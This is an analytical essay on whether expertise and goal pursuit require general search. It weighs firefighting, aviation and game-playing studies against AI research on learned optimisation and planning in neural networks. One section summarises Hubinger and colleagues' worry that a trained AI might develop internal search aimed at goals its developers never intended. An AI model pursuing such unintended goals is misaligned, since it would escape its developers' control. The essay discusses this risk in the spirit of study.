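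1. Firefighters sprayed foam from a ladder truck on the highway. The wind broke up the foam, and they retreated when the original fire flared up.
2. Machine shops made steel pipes that could hook over the side of the tank and deliver foam to the rim. The heat destroyed the foam.
3. The officers brought in more foam, some of it from an air force base. Some types couldn't be used together, and water didn't arrive fast enough.
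4. Specialists from an oil company climbed the tank with a hose, but their truck froze up.

Two men from another company then arrived and immediately knew what to do and where to get the equipment. The crews finally put the fires out with far more foam, wider hoses and a 3,700-foot water relay from a pond, and the whole operation took a week.

The local officers had thought of climbing the tank before the specialists tried it, and one captain had put out a similar rim fire that way years earlier. They decided against it because they didn't know how much the tank had weakened and didn't want to risk their men's lives for the oil. They also didn't have enough foam and water to make it succeed. According to the same captain, the men from the last company eventually put out the rim fire by climbing.

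Klein and colleagues counted 22 decision points at the station. In their table, they classify ten as matches to a familiar prototype, four as newly constructed options and eight (36%) as deliberated choices. But in the text they write that officers deliberated over roughly 59%, which would be 13. Counting the constructed options as deliberated doesn't explain the mismatch, because that gives only 55%. Even 36% is about five times the 7% for all the other incidents.

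The recognised decisions also tended to be faster. Six of the ten took less than a minute, while none of the other twelve did, and seven of those took more than five minutes. A slower method seems to have taken over where recognition failed, but the officers also had days to work with and several departments to consult, and either could have increased deliberation even in an ordinary fire. Klein and colleagues suspected that the deliberation had more to do with the group than with any individual's thinking.

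A general method should become slower in unfamiliar conditions but still find an answer. At the station, deliberation was slow and mostly unsuccessful until the officers found people who had fought such fires before. One captain said that before the consultants came, "our heads were like stone." The fire was unprecedented for him but not for the consultants, and their experience succeeded where his group's reasoning had not. It was not a fair test of reasoning alone, though, since even a perfect plan would have needed foam that had not yet arrived.

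### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

In August 1949 a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, trapped 16 firefighters, nearly all of them smokejumpers, who parachute into remote areas, and 13 died. *Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) reconstructs their last twenty minutes from survivors' accounts, the places where searchers found bodies and tools, and mathematical models of how fire spreads. Its times and speeds are estimates.

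The crew were walking down the gulch to the river when they saw fire blocking their way. They turned back uphill at about 5:45 p.m. The table gives the speeds of the crew and the fire in feet per minute.

| Stretch | Crew | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| From turning back to dropping their heavy tools | 170 | 170–280 |
| From there to where the foreman stopped | 360 | 360–610 |
| Beyond that point | about 400 | 600–750 |

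The men kept speeding up, but they were leaving the timber for dry, open grass, where the wind drove the fire even faster. Rothermel suggests they may not have recognised what the change of fuel meant. Earlier, one survivor had looked at the fire and decided it "wasn't bad". The crew had misread familiar signs before they faced anything new.

At about 5:55 the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had the fire roughly 50 yards behind him. A man 150 feet ahead of a fire that moves at 660 feet per minute, while he runs at 400, has

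150 / (660 − 400) ≈ 0.58 minutes,

or 35 seconds. Dodge stopped, lit the grass in front of him with a match and lay down in the patch it burned. The main fire had nothing to burn there and passed around him. He urged the others to join him, but no one did. One man reportedly shouted, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!"

Dodge told the Forest Service's inquiry that he had never heard of such a fire and that it had seemed "logical" to him, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mann Gulch Fire*. As a fire foreman, he would have known that fire can't cross ground with nothing left to burn. Firefighters usually apply that knowledge by moving to burned or bare ground, but none was within reach, so Dodge took the new step of burning some himself.

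He also seems to have imagined how the plan would go. Wildfire Today reports that he remembered telling the men nearby to wait until his fire had spread and its centre had cooled, then take refuge inside. This is a very short simulation of one idea, with no sign that he compared it with others. But he described it afterwards, and his fire spread sideways, straight up the slope, when anyone would have expected it to run up the gulch ahead of the main fire. Rothermel thinks the column of hot air above them may have briefly blocked the wind.

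The other men may have rejected the idea because they didn't recognise it. The two other survivors, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, thought Dodge's fire was meant to shield them from the main one. They ran up beside it and climbed through a gap in the cliffs at the top of the slope. A third man ran with them as far as the cliffs, but didn't go through the gap and died. Running was the obvious response, but nearly all the others who ran died.

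The U.S. Forest Service's *Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire* (1949) shows that the inquiry's chairman thought one of its main tasks was to find out whether Dodge had done enough to make the men follow him. Rothermel thinks the men paused for about 15 seconds at most, which is too short to explain an unfamiliar plan fully. A foreman who uses a standard procedure can rely on his crew to recognise it too, but if he improvises one, they have to trust him or work it out for themselves.

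### Flying on engine thrust

The crew of United Airlines Flight 232 had a familiar goal, to land the plane, but had lost the usual means of controlling it. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of their DC-10 broke apart in cruise flight. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* reports that the debris disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. *DC10, Sioux City USA, 1989* explains that the pilots could then steer only by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crashed while they were trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived.

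Airline pilots already know that an aircraft turns right if its left engine produces more thrust than its right, and that more thrust from both engines tends to raise the nose because the engines hang below the wings. In normal flight, pilots correct these side effects with the controls. On Flight 232, the crew had no other way to control the aircraft.

The crew already knew how thrust affects an aircraft, but they had to find out how much to change it, and when, on a damaged aircraft that responded slowly and imprecisely. They were at 37,000 feet when the engine failed, which gave them time to make a change, watch the result and adjust. Dodge had only one attempt, so he had to predict the result before acting.

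Trying something and watching what happens is a very general method, but it isn't look-ahead, because the pilot observes the result in the real aircraft instead of imagining it. Pilots can use it safely only when a failed attempt does little harm. The crew could correct a wrong thrust setting at 37,000 feet, but they might not have been able to correct one near the runway. Their limited control was enough to reach the airport but not to land safely.

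### Judging a game before playing it

Emergencies can't be repeated, so they don't show what people normally do with new problems. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) provides a more controlled test, using 121 made-up board games, almost all new to the participants. In each game, two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, as in noughts and crosses, but the board, the number of moves per turn or the rule for winning may differ. In some games, three in a row loses.

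The researchers showed 238 people the rules and an empty board. The participants estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. If d and w are these two probabilities, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the first player's expected payoff is

(1 − d)(2w − 1).

For example, a 20% chance of a draw and a 60% chance of winning otherwise give 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a slight advantage.

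The researchers then built a model of how people might reach these judgements.

1. It considers each possible move and the board just after it, but not the opponent's reply.
2. It scores the move by how much it helps the player's own goal and hinders the opponent's. It can do this from the rules alone, without having played the game.
3. It chooses a move at random, but makes better-scoring moves more likely.
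4. It plays about six whole games against itself in this way and uses the results to estimate the payoff.

The table shows how much of the variation in people's average judgements each model accounted for.

| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| One-step model | 81% |
| Search to a depth of about five, with more refined scoring | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, a much heavier general search method | 60% |
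| One-step model without the random choice of moves | 53% |
| Random play | 47% |

Because people's answers vary by chance, no model could be expected to explain much more than 82%, so the one-step model does about as well as possible. It also needs about 500 times fewer board evaluations than the deeper search. People's judgements were also sensible, since the correct payoff explained 62% of the variation in their judgements across the 78 games for which the researchers could calculate it.

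By the definition used here, the one-step model searches. Its search is fairly general, since the same procedure works for every game in the set, but it is very shallow. People who had no patterns specific to the game apparently didn't compensate by thinking many moves ahead. In van Opheusden and colleagues' four-in-a-row experiment, estimated planning depth increased with practice. Both results count against the idea that people search deeply when a task is new and stop searching as they learn to recognise patterns.

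The participants were estimating whether a game was fair, though, which may take less care than choosing a move. The researchers report that the same model also generally captures how people play their first game, so the result isn't limited to judgements of fairness. A more serious limitation is that all the games have familiar parts. Anyone who has played noughts and crosses knows to build a row and block the opponent's, so the "general" scoring may partly come from experience with similar games. The experiment doesn't show how people would handle a game whose pieces and goals were entirely unfamiliar.

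### Chess from shuffled starting positions

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row and leaves the rest of chess almost unchanged. The two bishops must stand on opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks. There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 pairs of squares for the knights, which leaves only one arrangement for the king and rooks:

16 × 6 × 10 = 960.

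This removes memorised openings and many of the templates that develop from them. It should also weaken chunks tied to particular squares, since masters recalled about a fifth less when experimenters mirrored the board. But forks, pins and undefended pieces work as before, so players keep many of their small patterns.

DeepMind's chess network did badly at Chess960, and it has no slower method to use when its patterns fail. People can take more time and use whatever patterns still apply. Stronger players still found better moves in Holding and Reynolds's partly randomised positions, and in the later version of that experiment they seemed to learn new patterns as they analysed. So even when people have to rely on search, it may soon give them new patterns to recognise.

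Results from Chess960 tournaments can't show whether strong players win by recognizing patterns that survive the shuffled starting position or by calculating better, because they can do both. Varying the time limit would help. If they rely mainly on small patterns, they should keep most of their advantage in very fast Chess960 games. If they rely on calculation, they should lose much more of it there than in fast games of ordinary chess, and regain it when they have plenty of time.

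### Adaptive expertise and unfamiliar military problems

In the 1980s the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, while adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work and can change them when conditions change. The commander at the chemical plant is a good example of an adaptive expert, because he knew that foam smothers a fire, water cools a tank and the two don't mix.

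The distinction helps explain how recognition can be useful in a new situation. A rule like "use foam on burning chemicals" gives no guidance once the tanks also need water, but knowing what foam does lets the commander decide when to use it. But if researchers call someone adaptive only after he has solved a new problem, the term merely describes his success. They would need to measure his understanding beforehand and see whether it predicts how he copes with the problem.

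Pounds and Fallesen (1998), in *Problem Solving of Mid-Career Army Officers*, studied how familiarity affects the way people say they solve problems. They asked 82 US Army leaders to discuss tactical problems, including an advance to capture a bridge and a hostage rescue. Some of the officers rated how familiar each problem was and how much they had relied on four approaches:

- recognition, or seeing the situation as one they knew
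- dominance, or looking for an option that beats the others on all or most important points
- analysis
- following a set procedure

Officers who were more familiar with a problem reported more recognition (p < .0001) and less use of dominance (p = .003). Based on the published statistics, familiarity accounted for about 32% of the variation in recognition and 20% in dominance. Familiarity had no significant relation to analysis or set procedures. So as recognition declined, officers reported comparing options more, but they didn't turn to the formal methods the Army had taught them.

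Officers facing unfamiliar problems were also more likely to write down everything they knew, sort out conflicting information and imagine the worst outcomes. Those who knew the type of problem were more likely to compare it with past experience and limit how many things they had to think about.

These are the officers' own descriptions of how they thought. Pounds and Fallesen also combined the two tactical problems in this analysis, so some of the apparent effect of familiarity could be due to differences between the hostage rescue problem and the bridge problem. Personal habit also seems to matter. Of the fourteen officers who gave full ratings for both problems, eleven used the same broad type of approach on both, although most of the fourteen found one problem more familiar than the other.

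The study partly supports the argument that unfamiliar enemies are a reason to keep the military decision-making process (MDMP). Officers seem to compare more options when a problem is new, but nobody scored their solutions for correctness, so the study can't show that comparing helped. Officers who were more familiar with a problem also chose plans that gave their own troops less protection. Pounds and Fallesen suggest that these officers' experience may have let them plan for setbacks in other ways. The officers may also have been overconfident.

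Comparing options also requires knowledge. An officer can't decide which plan best protects his troops without some idea of what the enemy might do. Pounds and Fallesen likewise say that recognition and dominance both depend on knowing something about the features of a situation, even when the situation as a whole is new.

### Recombined patterns or a slower general method

Experts may improvise successfully by recognising parts of a new situation and combining what they know about them, or by switching to a slower, more general method. Flight 232 shows that people can do both, since the pilots started from familiar effects of thrust and learned by trial how to steer with them. The two explanations lead to different predictions mainly when the parts are unfamiliar too. Extra time should then help very little if improvisation depends mostly on recombination, but if there is an effective general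 method, people should still make progress, only more slowly.

Recombination explains the escape fire and the chemical plant better, because Dodge had too little time for a long search and the commander at the plant used two standard methods. The pumping station also fits, because the officers dealt quickly with the ditch and the houses but struggled with the tank, whose condition they couldn't judge. The Army study is better evidence for a change of method, and the new games show that people can reason sensibly from rules with a small, fairly general search. None of these cases shows people succeeding through extensive general search in a situation they didn't understand.

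That may be because researchers have hardly tested it. The basic workings of both the new games and shuffled chess are familiar. Researchers could teach people how several parts of an invented machine work, then give them some faults that require a new combination of those parts and others that involve a part they have never seen. If more time helped only with the first type, recombination would be the better explanation.

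Famous emergencies can't show how reliable improvisation is, because people remember them for their outcomes. Suppose 100 crews in desperate situations each improvise and five succeed. If all five become well known and most of the other 95 don't, improvisation will look far more reliable than it is. If the main fire had reached Dodge a few seconds earlier, he would probably have died, and his idea might have looked foolish.

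The same distortion can affect how people interpret failures. Before the Mann Gulch hearings, an adviser to the U.S. Forest Service warned the Board that people might treat the deaths as proof that every earlier decision had been dangerous. Airlines could collect a fairer sample by giving many crews the same unfamiliar failure in a simulator and recording every attempt, including crashes.

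## Whether pursuing goals requires general search

The research on experts suggests a short argument against the need for general search:

1. Experts reach difficult goals.
2. They do so by recognising situations and briefly simulating one or a few actions.
3. Therefore general search is not necessary for powerful goal pursuit.

One clear case of achieving a difficult goal without any general search would prove that pursuing goals does not require general search.

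### Testing the premises

Experts reach difficult goals in some occupations but not in others. Chess masters and weather forecasters perform well when measured, most stock pickers don't, and nobody graded the fire commanders' decisions. These goals are difficult by human standards, and the strongest chess programs, which use search, play far better than any master.

The claim that experts rely on recognition and narrow simulation fits most of the evidence on ordinary expert work, but the very best performers may calculate more. Carlson repeated his chess analysis in Go, adding the results of a search program to a network that imitates human players. This improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2%, but made almost no difference for strong amateurs. The gain was similar for games from 2014–15, before computers could beat top professionals, and for games from 2025, so memorised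 computer moves can't explain it. Carlson concludes that the professionals were calculating, but as in chess, they may instead have recognised good moves that the network missed.

Even if elite players calculate a lot, they seem to do it within a set of moves that recognition could suggest. In Carlson's chess data, players rated above 3000 chose one of the 16 moves that the human-imitating network thought most likely in 99.7% of cases. (Sixteen is about half the legal moves in an average position, so this is a weak test.)

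Both premises are therefore roughly true of strong performers in fields with regular patterns, where people can do very well without general search. The conclusion goes beyond them if "powerful" means the ability to pursue many kinds of goals, including unfamiliar ones. Defenders of general search are mostly concerned with that wider ability.

### The case for search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worried that a trained AI system might pursue a goal its developers hadn't intended. To say when a system pursues a goal, they defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Under this definition, a person who designs a bottle cap is an optimiser because they search through possible designs,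 but the cap itself isn't one, even though it keeps water in the bottle.

By this definition, two systems could behave identically even though only one is an optimiser. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define" and that other people define it differently.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce a system that searches. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation power, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its budget on heuristics, which it has to divide among the N situations, or on a search procedure that works in all of them. If a procedure that contributes x bits to every decision costs f(x) to find, each situation receives

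(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The model leaves f open, so suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With four situations, the best design sets x to 2 and gives each situation 251 bits, hardly more than the 250 available from heuristics alone. With 100 situations, heuristics alone provide 10 bits each, while spending the whole budget on search provides almost 32.

The model depends heavily on assuming that every situation needs a completely different policy. Chess positions share forks, pins and pawn structures, so what a player learns from one position helps in many others. N should then be the number of different kinds of position, which may be small enough to favour heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague and that they made many questionable simplifications.

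Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search can be a compact way to store a complicated skill. Directions through one long maze may take hundreds of instructions, but a procedure for solving any maze can be short. Training that favours short programs might therefore find the general procedure even if it uses only one maze. But search takes time whenever the system acts, so they expect pressure for speed, which fire commanders also face, to favour ready-made heuristics.

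In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) argued that critics had too crude a picture of search. People planning a trip to the grocery store may start with the tightest constraint, such as finding a free hour, then choose a shop near wherever they will be and leave the route for later. They don't list complete plans and discard the bad ones.

A person can also create heuristics for a new problem by temporarily ignoring some of its constraints. If you ignore a maze's walls, the shortest way out is a straight line, and its length suggests which passages to try first. This heuristic works for any exit. The essay argues that heuristics generally depend on the environment more than on the goal, so a general procedure can reuse them when the goal changes. The procedure can also call itself to solve parts of a problem, which makes it an efficient solution for training to find.

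The essay defines general-purpose search as anything that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan. This avoids tying search to one method, but it makes the claim that broad competence needs search almost true by definition, because even a huge collection of heuristics would count as search if it produced good plans for a broad range of goals. The narrower definition used here, which requires generating candidates and predicting their results, leaves open whether broad competence needs search.

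*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes a stronger view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others who work on AI safety. On this view, developers can't stop a generally capable AI from being a goal-directed optimiser without losing that capability. If that is right, a collection of heuristics will always fall short of general competence.

### How heuristics can pursue a goal

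Heuristics can produce persistent, goal-directed behaviour if they respond to obstacles. Suppose a firefighter has to get someone out of a building and has learned three rules: use the stairs, use a window if the stairs are blocked, and call for a ladder if the window is too high. He will keep trying as conditions change, without predicting where any of his actions will lead. He will get stuck only if he meets an obstacle that none of his rules covers.

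ricraz, in *ricraz's shortform*, suggests that heuristics might combine into "subagents", which then combine into larger ones that are more goal-directed at each level. The post notes that this is an old idea and that Marvin Minsky described intelligence in a similar way in *Society of Mind*. It would explain how a system could become better at pursuing goals without acquiring a separate search procedure.

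But the higher levels need some way to choose when the heuristics below them disagree. If they predict what each suggestion would lead to, they are searching. They could avoid search by recognising which heuristic usually works in such situations, but then they may choose badly when the conflict is new.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. They also expected many networks of the time to be collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them.

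Chess was one of their examples of a task where this approach would not be enough. They thought a network that played chess well without a separate search procedure would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a chess network, at least in difficult puzzles, which partly supports their view.

### Exchanging knowledge for search

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which they wrote with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, shows what search can do with little knowledge. It uses means–ends analysis, the method that their chess player used when he looked for a way to give checkmate. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one, it works roughly like this:

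1. It compares the present situation with the goal and picks the most important difference, such as the largest disk being on the wrong peg.
2. It looks up an action that would remove this difference, which here means moving the disk.
3. If smaller disks are in the way, it makes moving them a new goal and starts again from step 1.

The same procedure can prove theorems in logic. It needs some knowledge, since a programmer must specify which actions are possible, which differences matter, and which actions reduce them. But this is far less than an expert knows about a problem, and the procedure could solve only fairly simple problems.

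In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a program can replace with learning. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks by the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. The networks searched 64 nodes, or positions, per move during training. For the comparison, Jones had them play on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes per move.

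With ten times as much training computation, a program could reach the same playing strength using only about a fifteenth as much computation per move. This held even when the search was reduced to a single node, where the network plays without looking ahead. Jones was surprised that one kind of computation could so easily replace the other, because he had thought that improving a program's play took much less computation during play than during training. His explanation is that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all the positions that might arise.

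The exchange is worthwhile only if the program makes a lot of similar decisions. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws (2022)* puts the cost of one node at about 4.1 million arithmetic operations for one of Jones's networks. Suppose that the network has had 10¹⁵ operations of training and needs 60 nodes per move to reach a certain rating. With ten times the training, it would need only 4 nodes, saving about 230 million operations per move. The extra training costs 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, so it pays for itself after

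9 × 10¹⁵ / (2.3 × 10⁸) ≈ 39 million

moves. People learn much faster than this, but they face the same trade-off. It makes sense for fire officers to learn patterns for house fires, which they will see again and again. For a problem that comes up once in a career, working out an answer at the time may be much cheaper, if they can do it.

Jones's result doesn't show that a program can do without search. His networks learned from games in which they searched before every move, so search during training partly replaced search during play. He also trained separate networks for each board size, and the computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in size. The best networks could play almost perfectly on a 9×9 board. In chess, which is much harder, networks still gain hundreds of Elo points from search.

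Later work supports parts of the result. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law (2024)* reports that Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. This is some evidence that the benefit of training isn't limited to Hex, but it doesn't test the rate at which training replaces search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* fitted a curve to Jones's measurements and accurately predicted the benefit of larger searches from smaller ones, but it isn't an independent check because it used the same data.

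*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking? (2025)* repeats a standard textbook observation that planning at the time of a decision is most effective when the decision maker's habits or judgements are poor but he can accurately predict what his actions will do. Somebody who has just learned the rules of Hex is in this position. The officers at the oil pumping station also lacked suitable habits, but they couldn't predict how the damaged tank would behave, so more search would have helped them much less than it helps a beginner at a board game.

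### Three objections to the argument from expertise

One objection is that selective simulation is already search, so experts who use it can't be examples of doing without search. Selective simulation does fit the term "search", since tree search in computer programs can be selective too. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that programmers had long thought they must examine every move, until a method that deliberately skips some proved much better at Go.

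The best reply is that the argument concerns only general search. The commander at the overpass tested several options, but his method would not have helped him choose a chess move. This reply is less convincing when people face new games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the model that best fits people's judgements uses a shallow but fairly general search. The argument from expertise should therefore be only that people often don't need much general search, which leaves open whether they could manage with none.

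Some of the disagreement may never go away, because people don't agree on what counts as search. *Searching for Search* argues that we can point to clear examples of search but don't know what the general class looks like, and that the class is probably much larger than the examples suggest.

Another objection is that experts and chess networks seem to manage without search only because the search happened earlier, when players analysed positions at home, other people worked out the procedures that firefighters inherit, or the networks were trained. The bottle cap example suggests a good reply. If a bottle cap isn't an optimiser just because its designer searched for a good design, then a fire commander isn't searching just because someone once worked out the procedure the commander follows.

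This reply shows that a person can act well without searching at the time, but not that good heuristics would exist if nobody had ever searched. Evolution is a better example because it gave plants useful responses to light and water without predicting their results. Hubinger and colleagues count evolution as an optimiser, but it isn't search by the definition used here. They also point out that plants' responses have to be very simple because they must work in a wide range of conditions. So heuristics can arise without look-ahead, but this may be a poor way to get complicated ones quickly.

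The strongest objection is that expertise is narrow. The patterns a chess master has learned don't help with fighting a fire, and even within one job people can be skilled at some tasks and poor at others. Perhaps people don't need general search within a specialty but do need it to move between specialties.

The best reply is that people can combine narrow skills. A commander who knows what foam and water do can use them to put out a fire, cool a tank or protect a building, without learning a new skill for each goal. Even johnswentworth thinks heuristics often still work when the goal changes. Someone who knows 20 actions can form 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences of three different ones, without having to practise them all.

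A person who combines familiar skills still has to find a sequence that works. Recognition may suggest one if the problem resembles an old problem. Otherwise he has to imagine some of the sequences or try them out, and imagining them is search. Combining skills therefore reduces the need for general search but probably doesn't eliminate it. The cases of successful improvisation fit this view, since the people in them mostly combined familiar parts. None of the cases shows somebody using recognition to solve a problem whose parts were all unfamiliar.

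### Signs of general search

Researchers could make progress on these questions by agreeing on what behavior would indicate general search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) proposed three signs that a system is planning: it copes with new situations, learns from relatively little data, and does better with extra time to compute. They tested a network on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, in which one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner and no model of the game, but it had memory and could process each position several times before moving.

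After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for the next best network. It also solved considerably more levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait before its first move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning (2025)* confirmed the benefit of waiting in a network of the same type, on levels harder than those in its training. That network apparently used the extra time to improve its plan, although nobody had programmed it to plan.

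These results are good evidence of planning but not of general search, because the network may have learned a procedure that works only in Sokoban. The table adds some more direct tests of generality.

| What researchers might observe | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a new goal in a familiar setting, without practice | The system can work out actions from a goal | The new goal needs the same actions as an old one |
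| Success under new rules, after only a description of them | It can predict results without experience of them | The rules resemble familiar ones |
| More success with extra time on unfamiliar problems | The extra thinking is useful | A specialised search, or slow recall |
| Fast learning from a few examples | It learns how the task works and then works out what to do | Knowledge of similar tasks |
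| A different choice after researchers disrupt its representation of a future move | It uses information about the future | It has learned the whole sequence as one pattern |

Changing the goal is an especially useful test because it separates knowing how a game works from knowing which moves usually win. Suppose researchers want a Hex program to lose. A program that runs a full search can do this by swapping the scores for winning and losing. A network that has learned to map positions to winning moves has no way to take in the new goal, so it will keep choosing moves that usually win. A network that also accepts a description of the goal might adapt, but researchers would have to make sure that its training hadn't included games played to lose.

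A system may also use extra time for something other than search. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* models thinking as an action that changes the system's internal state without predicting future events. A system could learn to think this way simply because it leads to more reward. Better results after a pause would then show that thinking helped, but not that the system had compared possible futures.

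Studies from 2025 and 2026 found learned planning in neural networks, shallow general search in people facing new games, and signs of calculation in elite players. These findings make the debate more concrete but don't settle it, because none of the studies tested whether one system can pursue widely different goals without general search. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that recent chess research concentrates on how players assess positions and choose moves, and pays less attention to explicit planning.

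Researchers could run a more direct test by asking experienced Hex players to lose on purpose, with five seconds per move in some games and several minutes in others, and comparing them with beginners who know only the rules. If the experienced players immediately did much better than the beginners, even with five seconds per move, their knowledge must be useful for more than the goal they had practised. If they needed the longer time limit to do better, they would probably be using search to adapt what they know.
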